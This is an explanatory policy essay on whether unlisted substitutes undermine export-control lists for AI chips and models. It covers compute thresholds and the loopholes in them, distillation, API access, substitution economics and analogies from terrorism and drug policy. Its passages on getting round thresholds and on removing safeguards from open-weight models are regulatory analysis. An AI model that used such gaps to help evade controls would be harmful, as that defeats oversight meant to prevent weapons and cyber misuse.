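# Whether substitutes defeat control lists for AI capabilities

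## Control lists, harmful functions and substitutes

A control list is a legal list of items, each defined by a technical description, whose transfer, possession or use a government restricts. Most control lists are part of export control, which requires a company to get a licence before sending a listed item abroad. The lists cover weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. States in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting countries, agree on a common munitions list and a common dual-use list, which each state applies through its own law. The 2025 versions of both are on the Arrangement's *Control Lists* page. The United States began applying export controls to AI in October 2022, starting with the chips used to train AI models, and has since tried to extend them to the models themselves.

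A common objection to control lists is that a buyer who cannot get a listed item may get the same result with an unlisted one. Anthropic raised this objection immediately when the US Commerce Department required a licence for foreign access to two of its models in June 2026. The department lifted the order on 30 June, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the ability that seemed to worry officials was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it could still be right.

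### How a list works

Entry 3A090 of the US Commerce Control List covers AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US controls on dual-use exports, sets out the entry's wording in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The Bureau scores each chip by "total processing performance", which is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can in theory perform, in trillions per second, times the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion such steps a second on 8-bit numbers scores 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800, the main threshold for the entry's top tier. A chip scoring as little as 1,600 also falls in the top tier if its performance density (roughly, its score divided by its area) is at least 5.92. A second, lower tier starts at 2,400 for chips with fairly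 low density and at 1,600 for denser ones.

The licence requirement then depends on where the chip is going. In the 2025 text, exporters needed a licence to send top-tier chips anywhere in the world, but second-tier chips only to certain groups of countries, including China. A licence requirement is not a ban, and officials can loosen a control without changing the entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) did this for some exports to China. Applications to send China chips scoring under 21,000 had faced a presumption of denial. Officials now judge them case by case if the chips also stay under a limit on memory bandwidth and the exporter meets a set of conditions.

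eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, as in force in August 2026, exempts unclassified software or technology from US export rules if someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further spread. Posting it on an open website is enough. The section makes exceptions for some encryption software and for files ready to feed into a machine that makes a gun, so lawmakers can keep published material under control when they want to. It has no such exception for AI models.

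Governments also usually cover gaps in their lists with a catch-all control, which restricts unlisted items when the exporter knows of, or is told of, a prohibited use or user. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls* describes the EU version, under which unlisted goods need authorisation if the buyer intends them for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) applies the US version to AI. It warns that supplying chips to train a model may need a licence if the supplier has "knowledge" that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Knowledge includes having reason to know, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule rescinded* explains, and exporters may not deliberately avoid finding out.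 Officials can also give a company this knowledge in a confidential "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence. The order to Anthropic took that form, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

A catch-all therefore works only as well as someone's information about the buyer allows. The main attraction of a list is that a listed item needs a licence whatever the buyer intends.

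### What there is to control in AI

Chips are physical goods and fit this system fairly well. Models fit it badly, and a few terms are needed to see why.

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how an AI model behaves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argues that the weights are the part worth guarding, because a model's general design is often public or easy to reconstruct. Weights are also stored as files, so a thief can copy them and quickly send them anywhere.

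The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, while anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, including to remove its safeguards. The *Framework* required no licence for open-weight models, consistent with how the Bureau usually treats published material.

Regulators use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a stand-in for the model's ability. A compute threshold is a legal trigger set at a given amount of training compute. The *Framework* set one at 10^26 operations for closed models, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. In May 2025 the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*.

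Access through an interface means using a model without holding its weights. The user types into a website, or connects a program to the model through an application programming interface (API), and receives only the answer. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that this is awkward for export control because the weights stay in the United States while companies sell the model's capabilities worldwide.

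Distillation is training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities. Someone with enough access to a closed model can send it a huge number of questions, train their own model on the answers, and end up with a rough copy.

### The item and the function

The *Framework* named the harms that worried US officials: help for non-experts in making weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, mass surveillance, and better military and intelligence systems. Each is a harmful function, meaning a result that a control is meant to prevent, as distinct from the item used to achieve it. Entry 3A090 mentions none of these functions. Its drafters instead restricted chips, which are several steps removed from the harms. Chips are used to train models, the models have abilities, and some people may misuse those abilities.

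It makes sense to write a list this way because an exporter can check a chip's score against a datasheet before anything has gone wrong, while no one can inspect a future cyberattack at the border. But at every step between the item and the function, something else might do the same job. Drafters can instead start from the purpose, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with its general purpose criterion, which bans anything in the treaty's field unless it is held for permitted purposes. US chip rules also refer to function in places. One licensing provision, reprinted in the January 2026 revision, gives case-by-case review where a foreign-made item not subject to the license requirement "performs the same function" as the American one.

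A substitute is an unlisted item, or a combination of items, that serves the same harmful function, fully or in part. Using a substitute differs from evasion, which is getting the listed item itself unlawfully, for example by smuggling chips or stealing weights. The *Framework* cites reports that Chinese companies bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries the controls did not cover. This was not substitution, because the companies got the listed chips, and it was evasion only if the purchases broke the rules in force at the time.

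Evasion and substitution call for different remedies, because better enforcement can reduce evasion but does nothing about a substitute that is legal to buy. People who take the risk of smuggling a chip presumably find the legal alternatives worse or more expensive, so an active black market, unlike substitution, is a sign that a list restricts something that matters.

### Four kinds of substitute

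Substitutes for a listed AI item come in four kinds, each with its own way past the list:

- A similar item just under the threshold: a chip that scores 2,399 with a performance density below 3.2, which falls outside both tiers of entry 3A090.
- A different kind of item: a downloaded open-weight model, for someone who wanted the chips to train a model of their own.
- Several permitted items used together: a large cluster of unlisted chips, since the entry measures each chip and not the cluster.
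- Access to a service in place of possession: a subscription to a closed model, or rented time on chips in someone else's data centre.

In practice, different kinds of substitute combine. A laboratory that distils a closed model starts with access to a service and ends with a different item, the distilled model, which it may then run on a cluster of permitted chips.

Access is the kind that least resembles older export control problems, and some evidence suggests that it matters. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports a test by the Law Reform Institute, which asked public models from four leading US developers plain questions about military equipment, without using tricks to get round their safeguards. Working with an expert in classifying defence exports, the testers judged that every model produced information likely to fall under US arms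 export rules in at least one category of equipment. The test shows that restricted information can come out of an unrestricted service, but the testers built nothing from the answers, so it does not show whether the information was good enough to use.

Some inputs, called complements, are needed whichever route is taken, so controlling one affects many substitutes at once. Computing power to run a model is the obvious candidate in AI, because a closed model, an open-weight model and a distilled copy all need it, though in very different amounts.

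### Four questions in place of one

Control lists can nearly always be circumvented, but that does little to settle whether they are useful, because substitutes differ so much in how well they replace the listed item. A substitute may be complete, meaning as good as the listed item in every way that matters for the harm, or it may be inferior, more expensive or available only later. A control that delays an adversary by two years and leaves them with an inferior substitute has achieved something, even though they have circumvented it.

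A control's effect on a given actor is the difference between what that actor could do with the listed item and the best it can do without it. Measuring this difference requires asking who can circumvent the control, at what cost, with what loss of quality, and after what delay.

The question *by whom* comes first because the answers to the others depend on it. A state with its own chip industry, a criminal group and a lone amateur have different budgets and goals. The amateur would not have trained a frontier model anyway, so a chip threshold doesn't directly constrain that person, but the release of a strong open-weight model may greatly change what they can do.

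The cost of a substitute can sometimes be estimated on paper. A chip that scores 21,000 is above the limit for the new case-by-case review, and a buyer would need nearly nine chips that score 2,399 to match its arithmetic. The real cost would be higher, because nine chips need more power and wiring and lose time passing data between them. The chips would also have to be physically large relative to their speed to stay under the density limit. A government might readily pay for all this, while a small firm might give up.

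A substitute's loss of quality has to be judged by how well it performs the harmful function. A model that writes worse essays than the best closed model may still find software flaws just as well, so someone planning a break-in would lose nothing by using it. Conversely, a model that scores almost as well on general tests may fail at the one long, difficult task that the harm depends on.

Delay matters most when defenders can use the time. The open-weight lag is the time it takes an open-weight model to match an ability that a closed model already has. This is roughly the longest that restricting the closed model can keep the ability from people who can run the open one. Preparation time is the related period in which defenders can act before an ability becomes available without safeguards, for instance by repairing the software flaws that a new model can find. Six months spent repairing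 the worst flaws may protect people better than a two-year delay in which nobody does anything.

US law has had a version of this inquiry for decades, called foreign availability. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 768.2 Foreign availability described* defines it as a finding that a comparable item is available in fact from a non-US source, in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective. The test is sensible for machine tools, but it compares one item with another and ends in a yes or a no, so it can't easily account for a substitute that is inferior, late or of a different kind. Just Security similarly objects that officials apply the test to specific items one at a time, and that it was not designed for foreign models that can generate controlled information across many categories.

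### What each kind of evidence can show

The wording of a rule shows what is lawful to obtain. It cannot show that the unlisted thing works, or that anyone wants it.

Economic models show when closing one option makes people switch to another, and how far a restriction can push them towards something worse. Their conclusions depend on assumptions about how easily one thing replaces another. Statistical studies estimate this ease of substitution from real behaviour, but usually for ordinary goods or crimes, so the estimates may not apply to a state that would give up almost anything to get a weapon.

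The history of arms treaties and export controls is useful because the outcomes are known, and archives often show what the restricted party was thinking. But there are few cases, and each outcome had many causes. Most cases also involve ships, missiles and machines, which take years to build and cannot be copied like a file.

Experiments on AI models come closest to measuring loss of quality directly, because a tester can give a restricted model and an unrestricted alternative the same task. But a test task only approximates real misuse, and the results go out of date within months as new models appear.

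The record of AI restrictions since 2022 covers the items in question and shows what companies and governments did. It is short, and much of it is secret or comes from parties with a stake in the answer. Even a good account of what happened has to be compared with an estimate of what the restricted actors would have done if the listed items had stayed on sale, because no one can observe that.

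## What the wording of AI control rules leaves outside

The most detailed attempt to put AI models on a control list was entry 4E091 of the US Commerce Control List. The Bureau of Industry and Security added it in January 2025, as part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, to cover the weights of the most powerful closed models. Exporters would have needed a licence to send them anywhere in the world. The rule made an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries and territories, but most other applications would have faced a presumption of denial.

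No exporter ever had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Compliance was due to start on 15 May 2025, but that week the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security told enforcement staff not to apply the rule (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). Some sources, including Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* and the title of the Mondaq article, date the rescission to that month, although the Mondaq article itself correctly describes a plan to rescind. The Bureau formally rescinded the rule a year and a half later in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also restricts some exports of chips to foreign data centres. The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026) and removed entry 4E091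 from the control list (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

So the entry can't show how exporters or foreign buyers would have reacted to it, but several of its clauses deal directly with substitutes and show how its drafters handled them.

### Entry 4E091, clause by clause

The entry covered the "parameters" (any values learned in training) of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. The count included later training, such as fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model using specially chosen data, but excluded collecting and preparing data. A technical note shows how to count the operations for a simple network with N parameters. Each item of training data takes 2N operations to produce an output and 4N to work out how to adjust the parameters, so training on D items takes 6ND operations. By this formula, a model with a trillion parameters reaches 10^26 operations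 after about 17 trillion items.

The Bureau of Industry and Security chose 10^26 partly because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would have achieved nothing.

Another note dealt with models that learn from the output of other models. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations spent generating that data too. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it. As written, the note would have covered much distillation. But someone who distils a closed model through its public interface may not know how much compute went into it, because developers often keep that figure private.

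Three exclusions narrowed the entry:

- **Published weights.** The entry kept the usual exemption for published material. The Bureau knew of no open-weight model above 10^26 operations at the time, and judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now".
- **Closed models behind the best published one.** Officials would estimate how many operations it would take, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. A closed model trained with fewer operations than this matching figure fell outside the entry. Better algorithms could not lower the figure.
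- **Further training of a published model.** A developer could add up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations to a published model, or 25 percent of what seems to be the matching figure (the cross-reference is loosely drafted), whichever was higher. The Bureau's own introduction to the rule gives 2 × 10^25, and a summary on Mondaq gives 10^25 or 10 percent. The figures here are those in the entry itself.

The Bureau justified the second exclusion by arguing that nobody has a reason to steal a model if a better one is free to download.

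### Three hypothetical models

Suppose the best open-weight model took 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train, and officials set the matching figure at the same level. The allowance for further training is 25 percent of that figure, or 4 × 10^25 operations. Three companies each want to send a closed model's weights abroad.

| Model | How the company made it | Total operations | Licence needed under 4E091? |
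|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trained from scratch with 1.6 × 10^26 operations, then fine-tuned with 0.3 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^26 | Yes |
| B | Trained from scratch with 1.4 × 10^26 operations, using secret methods that make it better than any published model | 1.4 × 10^26 | No |
| C | Downloaded the best open-weight model and fine-tuned it with 0.3 × 10^26 operations | 1.9 × 10^26 | No |

Models A and C have had the same amount of training and could be equally capable. Treating them differently still makes some sense, because a foreign buyer who couldn't get Model C could download the same starting point and would only have to repeat the last sixth of the work. But that sixth is still a lot of computing, and if the company had spent it on teaching the model to find software flaws, Model C could be much better at the harmful function than anything free to download. The company would have needed a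 licence if it had added 0.5 × 10^26 operations instead of 0.3 × 10^26.

Model B is a clearer failure of drafting. The Bureau meant to exclude closed models that were *less powerful* than the best open one, but the text excluded those trained with *fewer operations* than that open model. A closed model can easily be more powerful despite using fewer operations, and the Bureau observed that closed developers had private algorithms that got more ability out of the same compute. Model B outperforms every published model, yet the text still excludes it from control. The same wording could require a licence for an inefficiently trained closed model even if a better model were freely available.

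Whether Model B needs a licence also depends on the date. In January 2025, no open-weight model was known to exceed 10^26 operations, so the matching figure was presumably lower than that, and Model B would have needed a licence. A developer anywhere, including in China, could have changed this by publishing a stronger model.

### Thresholds that trigger duties

Most other compute thresholds put duties on developers rather than restricting who can have a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) lists the developer's resulting duties: testing the model, assessing and reducing the risks, collecting information about serious incidents, and keeping the model secure. About 20 models appeared to be over this threshold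 at the end of 2024, when no known model had crossed 10^26. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, and change the threshold as technology improves.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Developers of these models must publish a report when they release a new one and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

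New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same 10^26 figure, plus a condition that the training compute cost more than $100 million. That version also covered models distilled from such a model using more than $5 million of compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it closer to California's. It requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

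A developer who stays below one of these thresholds escapes some scrutiny, but this doesn't give buyers access to anything the law had denied them. It affects substitution indirectly, because a model that its developer never had to test may turn out to be a good substitute for a restricted one, and officials may be slow to notice.

### Four gaps in compute thresholds

Pistillo and Villalobos identify four ways to raise a model's ability without raising the number a threshold applies to. They wrote about the EU AI Act and Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US order that required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the problems apply to any rule with this kind of threshold.

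Further training is the simplest way around a compute threshold. The executive order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted, so a developer could train a model to just below the threshold and then improve it. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, because at about that point it raises a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, roughly 2 percent. This rule works better for general ability than for specific harms. Their paper also compares three families of fine-tuned models with the models they came from, and finds that fine-tuning can make a large difference on narrow tasks. In all three families, fine-tuning took less than 10 percent of the original compute, so it would not have counted under the proposed rule.

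Developers can also use an existing model, often a larger one, to teach a new one. Distillation is the best-known way to do this. Neither the order nor the EU act specifies whether the teacher's compute counts if the teacher was under the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for reuse reducing the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. Under a 10^26 threshold, a model trained this way with only 10^25 operations of its own might then deserve the same attention as one trained from scratch with 10^26.

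A related technique is to enlarge a trained model and continue training it, which takes less compute than training the larger model from scratch. The proposed fix is to count the compute used for the expansion and assume a saving of 20 to 76 percent. With a 20 percent saving, a developer would need 8 × 10^25 operations to match a model trained from scratch with 10^26, and with a 76 percent saving, only 2.4 × 10^25. A regulator would have to choose a figure within this range, and any choice would be too strict for some models and too lax for others.

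Computation at the time of use is the hardest gap to close. A model that gets more computing power for each answer, for instance to try a problem many times, can match one that had much more training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the most efficient amount of computation per answer usually reduces the training computation needed by a factor of about 100. For mathematics and coding, they suggest that still larger increases can reduce it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They recommend that regulators take this into account, but a regulator looking at a newly trained model can't know how much computing power its users will later run it with.

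These savings are rough estimates because, as Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge, they come from experiments not designed to measure them. The paper presents its four techniques as examples and mentions others, such as connecting a model to additional software.

### Whether a gap is worth using

A gap in a rule's text lets someone lawfully stay outside the rule, but they may gain nothing by doing so. A company that avoids the EU's duties by training a smaller model and spending more on each answer saves some testing and paperwork costs, but it pays more to serve every customer for as long as it sells the model. For a popular product, the extra cost would probably exceed the savings. Someone who needs only a few answers, such as the plan for a single attack, might pay little extra.

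Entry 4E091 would have given developers a stronger reason to stay under the line than a duty to publish a report does. A developer just over the line would have faced a presumption of denial if it wanted to send its weights to a company based outside the United States and the 18 partners. Nobody knows how many developers would have stayed under the line, because the Bureau never enforced the entry.

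There is also a good case for compute thresholds as a first filter, which is how Pistillo and Villalobos see them. Compute correlates imperfectly with ability. Developers set a compute budget before training begins, so they and regulators can tell in advance which models will need attention, whereas dangerous abilities can't be tested until a model exists. A high threshold also exempts most small developers. Governor Gavin Newsom put the opposing view when he vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, asking whether regulators should look at a system's actual risks whatever it cost to train. But someone has to decide which of a very large number of systems to examine, and compute is an easy way to start.

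How much a threshold's errors matter depends largely on what crossing it triggers. If it triggers an evaluation, the developer of a harmless model loses some time, and the European Commission can still designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Entry 4E091 relied almost entirely on the count of operations. A model below the threshold needed no licence under the entry, however dangerous it was, and officials would have had to use catch-all controls to stop it.

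### "Required" technology and "specially designed" software

With entry 4E091 gone, a model may still fall under older list entries that do not mention AI. Kolja Brockmann explains how in a 2026 paper for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Control lists usually attach software and technology to a physical item. Software comes under control if a list names it, or if someone "specially designed or modified" it for developing, producing or using a listed item. Technology, which could include a trained model, means specific information needed for the same purposes. It comes under control only if it is "required" for the item to reach or exceed the performance the list describes.

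These tests work fairly well for a specialised model. If a manufacturer trains a model on its own test data so that a listed radar can track more targets, the purpose is clear from the training data and the finished product. SIPRI notes that many arms producers prepare their own data in this way, which makes classification easier.

A general-purpose model might help an engineer improve the same radar, but its developer didn't design it for radars, and the engineer could probably have managed without it. It's also hard to say that a model is required for any one listed item when it is somewhat useful for thousands of them. General models therefore tend to fall outside the controls, even though they may serve more harmful functions than specialised ones.

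Software and information in the public domain are also exempt from both tests. An open-weight model made for general use will usually fall outside the controls, both because it is in the public domain and because it is not "specially designed". Governments interpret "specially designed" differently, so the same file may need a licence in one country but not in another.

The wording of the rules caused trouble when the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department extends export controls to advanced AI models* (2026), the order did not identify any controlled item for which the models were necessary or required. The firm adds that entry 4E091 had covered only weights and had left open whether a model as a whole counts as technology.

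SIPRI suggests clearer official guidance and new list entries for particular sensitive uses, such as facial recognition. It does not recommend listing every widely useful model, which would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

### Why controlling weights does not control outputs

The January 2025 rule placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or an API. The Bureau of Industry and Security left this access open so that people around the world could benefit from the best models while the weights stayed somewhere secure. A foreign user who could not obtain the weights could still ask the model questions. Such access only partly substitutes for having the weights, because the developer keeps its safeguards in place and can close the account. But partial access may be enough if the harmful function needs just one good answer.

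Some of a model's answers may already be controlled for a different reason. Just Security argues that US export rules define controlled technical information by its content, so it doesn't matter whether an engineer or a model wrote it. An answer also doesn't count as published just because the public can use the model. The model may combine scattered facts into something no one has published, and it sends the result to one person. On this view, the company that runs a closed model is probably the exporter of any controlled information the model produces, and may be liable even if the user tricked the model.

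It is hard to see how a company could comply with the rules, because deciding whether a technical document is controlled can take an expert hours, and the answer depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can lie about. Blocking every topic the rules cover would make the model useless for a lot of ordinary engineering. Just Security proposes that officials concentrate on the most sensitive fields and not demand perfect compliance.

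The United States has treated services inconsistently. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export, since the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The November 2026 rule departs from that advice for some data centres. The June 2026 order went further for models by treating API access as a controlled "release", according to Mayer Brown.

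Even that reading would not cover the outputs of an open-weight model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on a computer in their own country, so no company abroad sends them the outputs.

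## Economic models of substitution and the statistical studies that test them

A state that agrees to give up one weapon can spend the money it saves on another. In *Mechanics of some limited disarmament measures*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Ferguson (1961) used simple economics to study how much such agreements affect military power. Ferguson concluded that a limit generally has more effect when it covers a broader class of weapons. A treaty that limited all long-range bombers, for example, would leave fewer ways to spend the savings than one that limited a single type.

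Ferguson still saw some value in narrow limits. If one agreement makes later ones easier to reach, part of the credit for those belongs to the first. Several narrow limits can also reinforce each other, at least under the paper's restrictive assumptions, and may make it disproportionately hard to build a secret force. Even a ban on an inefficient weapon that nobody uses can have some effect, which makes sense if a state would turn to that weapon after losing its first choice.

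### How easily one item replaces another

Economists often describe substitution with a "constant elasticity of substitution" function. For a buyer who can use a listed item and an unlisted one, it is:

F = (a·x^r + (1 − a)·y^r)^(1/r), where s = 1/(1 − r)

F is how much of the harmful function the buyer achieves. The buyer uses an amount x of the listed item and an amount y of the unlisted one. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much the listed item contributes. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily one item replaces the other. If the listed item becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to the unlisted one, the buyer raises the ratio of y to x by about s percent. The number r is another way of writing s that keeps the formula short.

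Suppose a = 0.5, both items cost 1 per unit, and the buyer has a budget of 1. With no control, the buyer does best by splitting the money evenly, so x and y are both 0.5 and F is 0.5. If the government bans x, the buyer spends the whole budget on y, and F becomes 0.5^(1/r).

| Elasticity s | r | F after the ban | Share of the original 0.5 that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or below | 0 or below | 0 | 0% |
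| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.125 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 84% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.46 | 93% |
| Perfect substitutes | 1 | 0.5 | 100% |

In every row the buyer spent half the budget on the listed item before the ban, but the ban prevents the harm completely at s = 1 and barely matters at s = 10. Heavy reliance on an item is therefore a poor guide to whether listing it will do any good, and officials also need to know what buyers would do without it.

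The same loss can be expressed as the extra money the buyer must spend to get back to the original result. At s = 2, the buyer has to double the budget. At s = 10, an extra 8 percent is enough. At s = 1 or below, no budget is large enough, because the unlisted item is useless by itself.

A small loss can still prevent a harm that requires a minimum level of F. At s = 10, the same budget is no longer enough for a plan that needs 0.48, though it is still enough for one that needs 0.4.

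The formula also helps explain when narrow bans reinforce each other. Suppose the buyer spreads the budget evenly over ten interchangeable items with s = 10. Listing one item removes about 1 percent of the function, listing five removes 7 percent, and listing nine removes 23 percent. Listing the tenth removes the remaining 77 percent. Each ban removes more than the one before, so someone who judged the policy by its first few entries would wrongly conclude that it was pointless. This pattern holds only when s is above 2. At exactly 2, each ban removes a tenth of the original function, and below 2 the early bans remove the most.

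The tenth item in this example is the difficult one for AI, because a list that covers nearly all good substitutes may achieve little if one it leaves out is a model that anyone can download.

The model is crude. It assumes a fixed budget, but a government that badly wants a weapon can raise its budget. It also treats s as constant, although people usually get better at using a substitute with practice, so a ban that hurts a lot in its first month may hardly matter two years later.

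### What a delay is worth

A simple way to include time is to write the value of a control as:

V = m·h − c

A control list that people will certainly bypass is still worth having if m·h is greater than c, where m is the number of months before they bypass it, h is the harm it prevents in each of those months, and c is its total cost, including lost trade, lost research and enforcement.

Suppose a control prevents $10 million of harm a month and costs $4 million a month, and people find an equally good substitute for the controlled item after six months. If officials then repeal the control, it will have prevented $60 million of harm at a cost of $24 million, for a net gain of $36 million. If they leave it in force, it will keep costing $4 million a month without preventing further harm. After 15 months its total cost will equal the harm it prevented, and each additional month will add $4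 million to the net loss. Officials who expect a control list to fail therefore need a plan for removing items from it.

Only harm that never happens belongs in h. If a group carries out the same attack six months later, the control has prevented no harm unless defenders used the delay to limit the damage, for instance by repairing the software flaw that the attackers meant to exploit. With theft, a delay alone can prevent some harm, because a gang that can't steal for six months doesn't necessarily steal twice as much afterwards.

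A list isn't worth having if everyone who matters can already get an equally good substitute, because m is then zero. This was in effect Anthropic's objection to the order restricting two of its models in June 2026. A list can also do harm by prompting people to develop a substitute sooner or to switch to something worse. In the second case h is negative, so a longer delay does more harm.

Different people get round a control at different times, so a full calculation needs separate values of m and h for each group. Nobody has good figures for AI, but in studies of terrorism, drugs and weapons programmes, researchers could count what people did after governments closed off one option.

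### Metal detectors and other kinds of attack

US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973. The economist William Landes found in 1978 that far fewer hijackings occurred afterwards, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. One can't tell from a count of hijackings whether the would-be hijackers gave up or did something else.

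In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) studied several kinds of attack together, using quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They combined vector autoregression, which predicts the number of attacks of each kind from the earlier numbers of every kind, with intervention analysis, which tests whether the numbers shift when a policy begins. They applied this combined method to six policies.

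Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats. But *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* reports that kidnappings, assassinations and "barricade missions", in which attackers seize a place and hold hostages, increased. A kidnapping can serve much the same purpose as a hijacking, since both produce hostages to bargain with. Walter Enders expected this sort of switching because, he argued, terrorist groups economise on scarce resources as businesses do, and move to similar kinds of attack when one requires more resources than before.

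Hijackings and diplomatic incidents are complements in the economist's sense, because a restriction on one reduced both. This sense is looser than the one in which a complement is an input that every route to a harm requires.

According to the US National Science Foundation, Todd Sandler concluded that attackers who switched from well-guarded buildings to people may have caused fewer incidents but more casualties. If so, a government that measured success by the number of attacks could have been pleased with a policy that increased casualties.

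Metal detectors may still have been worthwhile even if some terrorists switched to other attacks. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) compared them with better security at US embassies, tougher US terrorism laws and the 1986 US strike on Libya, and judged the detectors the most successful of the four. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, rates airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings. A review summarised by Public Safety Canada reached a similar conclusion about hijackings, but warned of possible displacement to other attacks and found almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism policies in general. The drop in hijackings is therefore fairly well supported, but the size of the switch to other attacks is much less certain.

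A history of one terrorist group might explain why it gave up hijacking, perhaps from its members' own letters. It couldn't show how many kidnappings around the world happened because of airport screening. To estimate that number, a researcher needs counts of hijackings and kidnappings over many years and a policy with a clear starting date. Even then, another event in early 1973, when screening began, could account for part of the change.

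Metal detectors and control lists both make one method harder without changing what anyone wants. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) describes such defensive measures as ways to raise the cost of an attack or lower its chance of success. It contrasts them with offensive measures, which are meant to capture or kill terrorists. Offensive measures, including those that destroy a group's assets, reduce what the group can spend on any method. In the elasticity model, halving the budget halves F whatever the value of s, so attackers can't make up the loss by switching methods.

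### A crackdown on drug ingredients

In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of a chemical needed to make methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) tracks what happened to prices, purity, health and crime. In California, prices and purity had been stable while use was rising. After the disruption, the price rose from $30 to $100 a gram within four months, and purity fell from 90 percent to under 20 percent.

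Hospital admissions involving amphetamines fell by half, admissions for treatment fell by 35 percent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 percent. But Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

The price returned to $30 within four months of its peak. Purity, hospital admissions and arrests took longer, approaching their earlier levels within about 18 months. Measuring the delay by price alone would put it at well under a year.

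Dobkin and Nicosia thought this might be the US Drug Enforcement Administration's (DEA) greatest success in disrupting the supply of a major illegal drug. They attributed the success to the small number of suppliers selling the ingredient, in a conclusion that the blog post *It's hard to change a market* quotes. They doubted that anyone could repeat it with cocaine or heroin, whose supply is less centralised.

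Later attempts partly support this. US states restricted pharmacy sales of medicines containing an ingredient of methamphetamine, which cut the number of laboratories making the drug in a state by 36 percent. Consumption and drug arrests did not measurably change, probably because people bought methamphetamine made elsewhere. In the Czech Republic, where small producers had dominated the market, *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (2020) found that controls on ingredients did not clearly suppress the market or reduce poisonings. Organised crime groups and foreign suppliers became more involved. The controls mostly changed who supplied the drug in the Czech Republic, and probably in the US states too.

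The 1995 crackdown still passes the test in the delay model if preventing hospital admissions and drug use was worth more than the cost of the operation. Its benefits lasted for months, and an overdose prevented in one year is not necessarily postponed to the next.

### Listing drugs one by one or as a class

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine, and chemists can alter it to make similar drugs, called analogues. The DEA used to add these to its list of controlled drugs one at a time. A temporary listing typically took more than a year, and new analogues kept appearing in the meantime. In February 2018 the DEA issued a temporary order covering every unlisted analogue that differed from fentanyl in one or more of five specified ways. The order put them all in the strictest category, including substances that no one had yet made.

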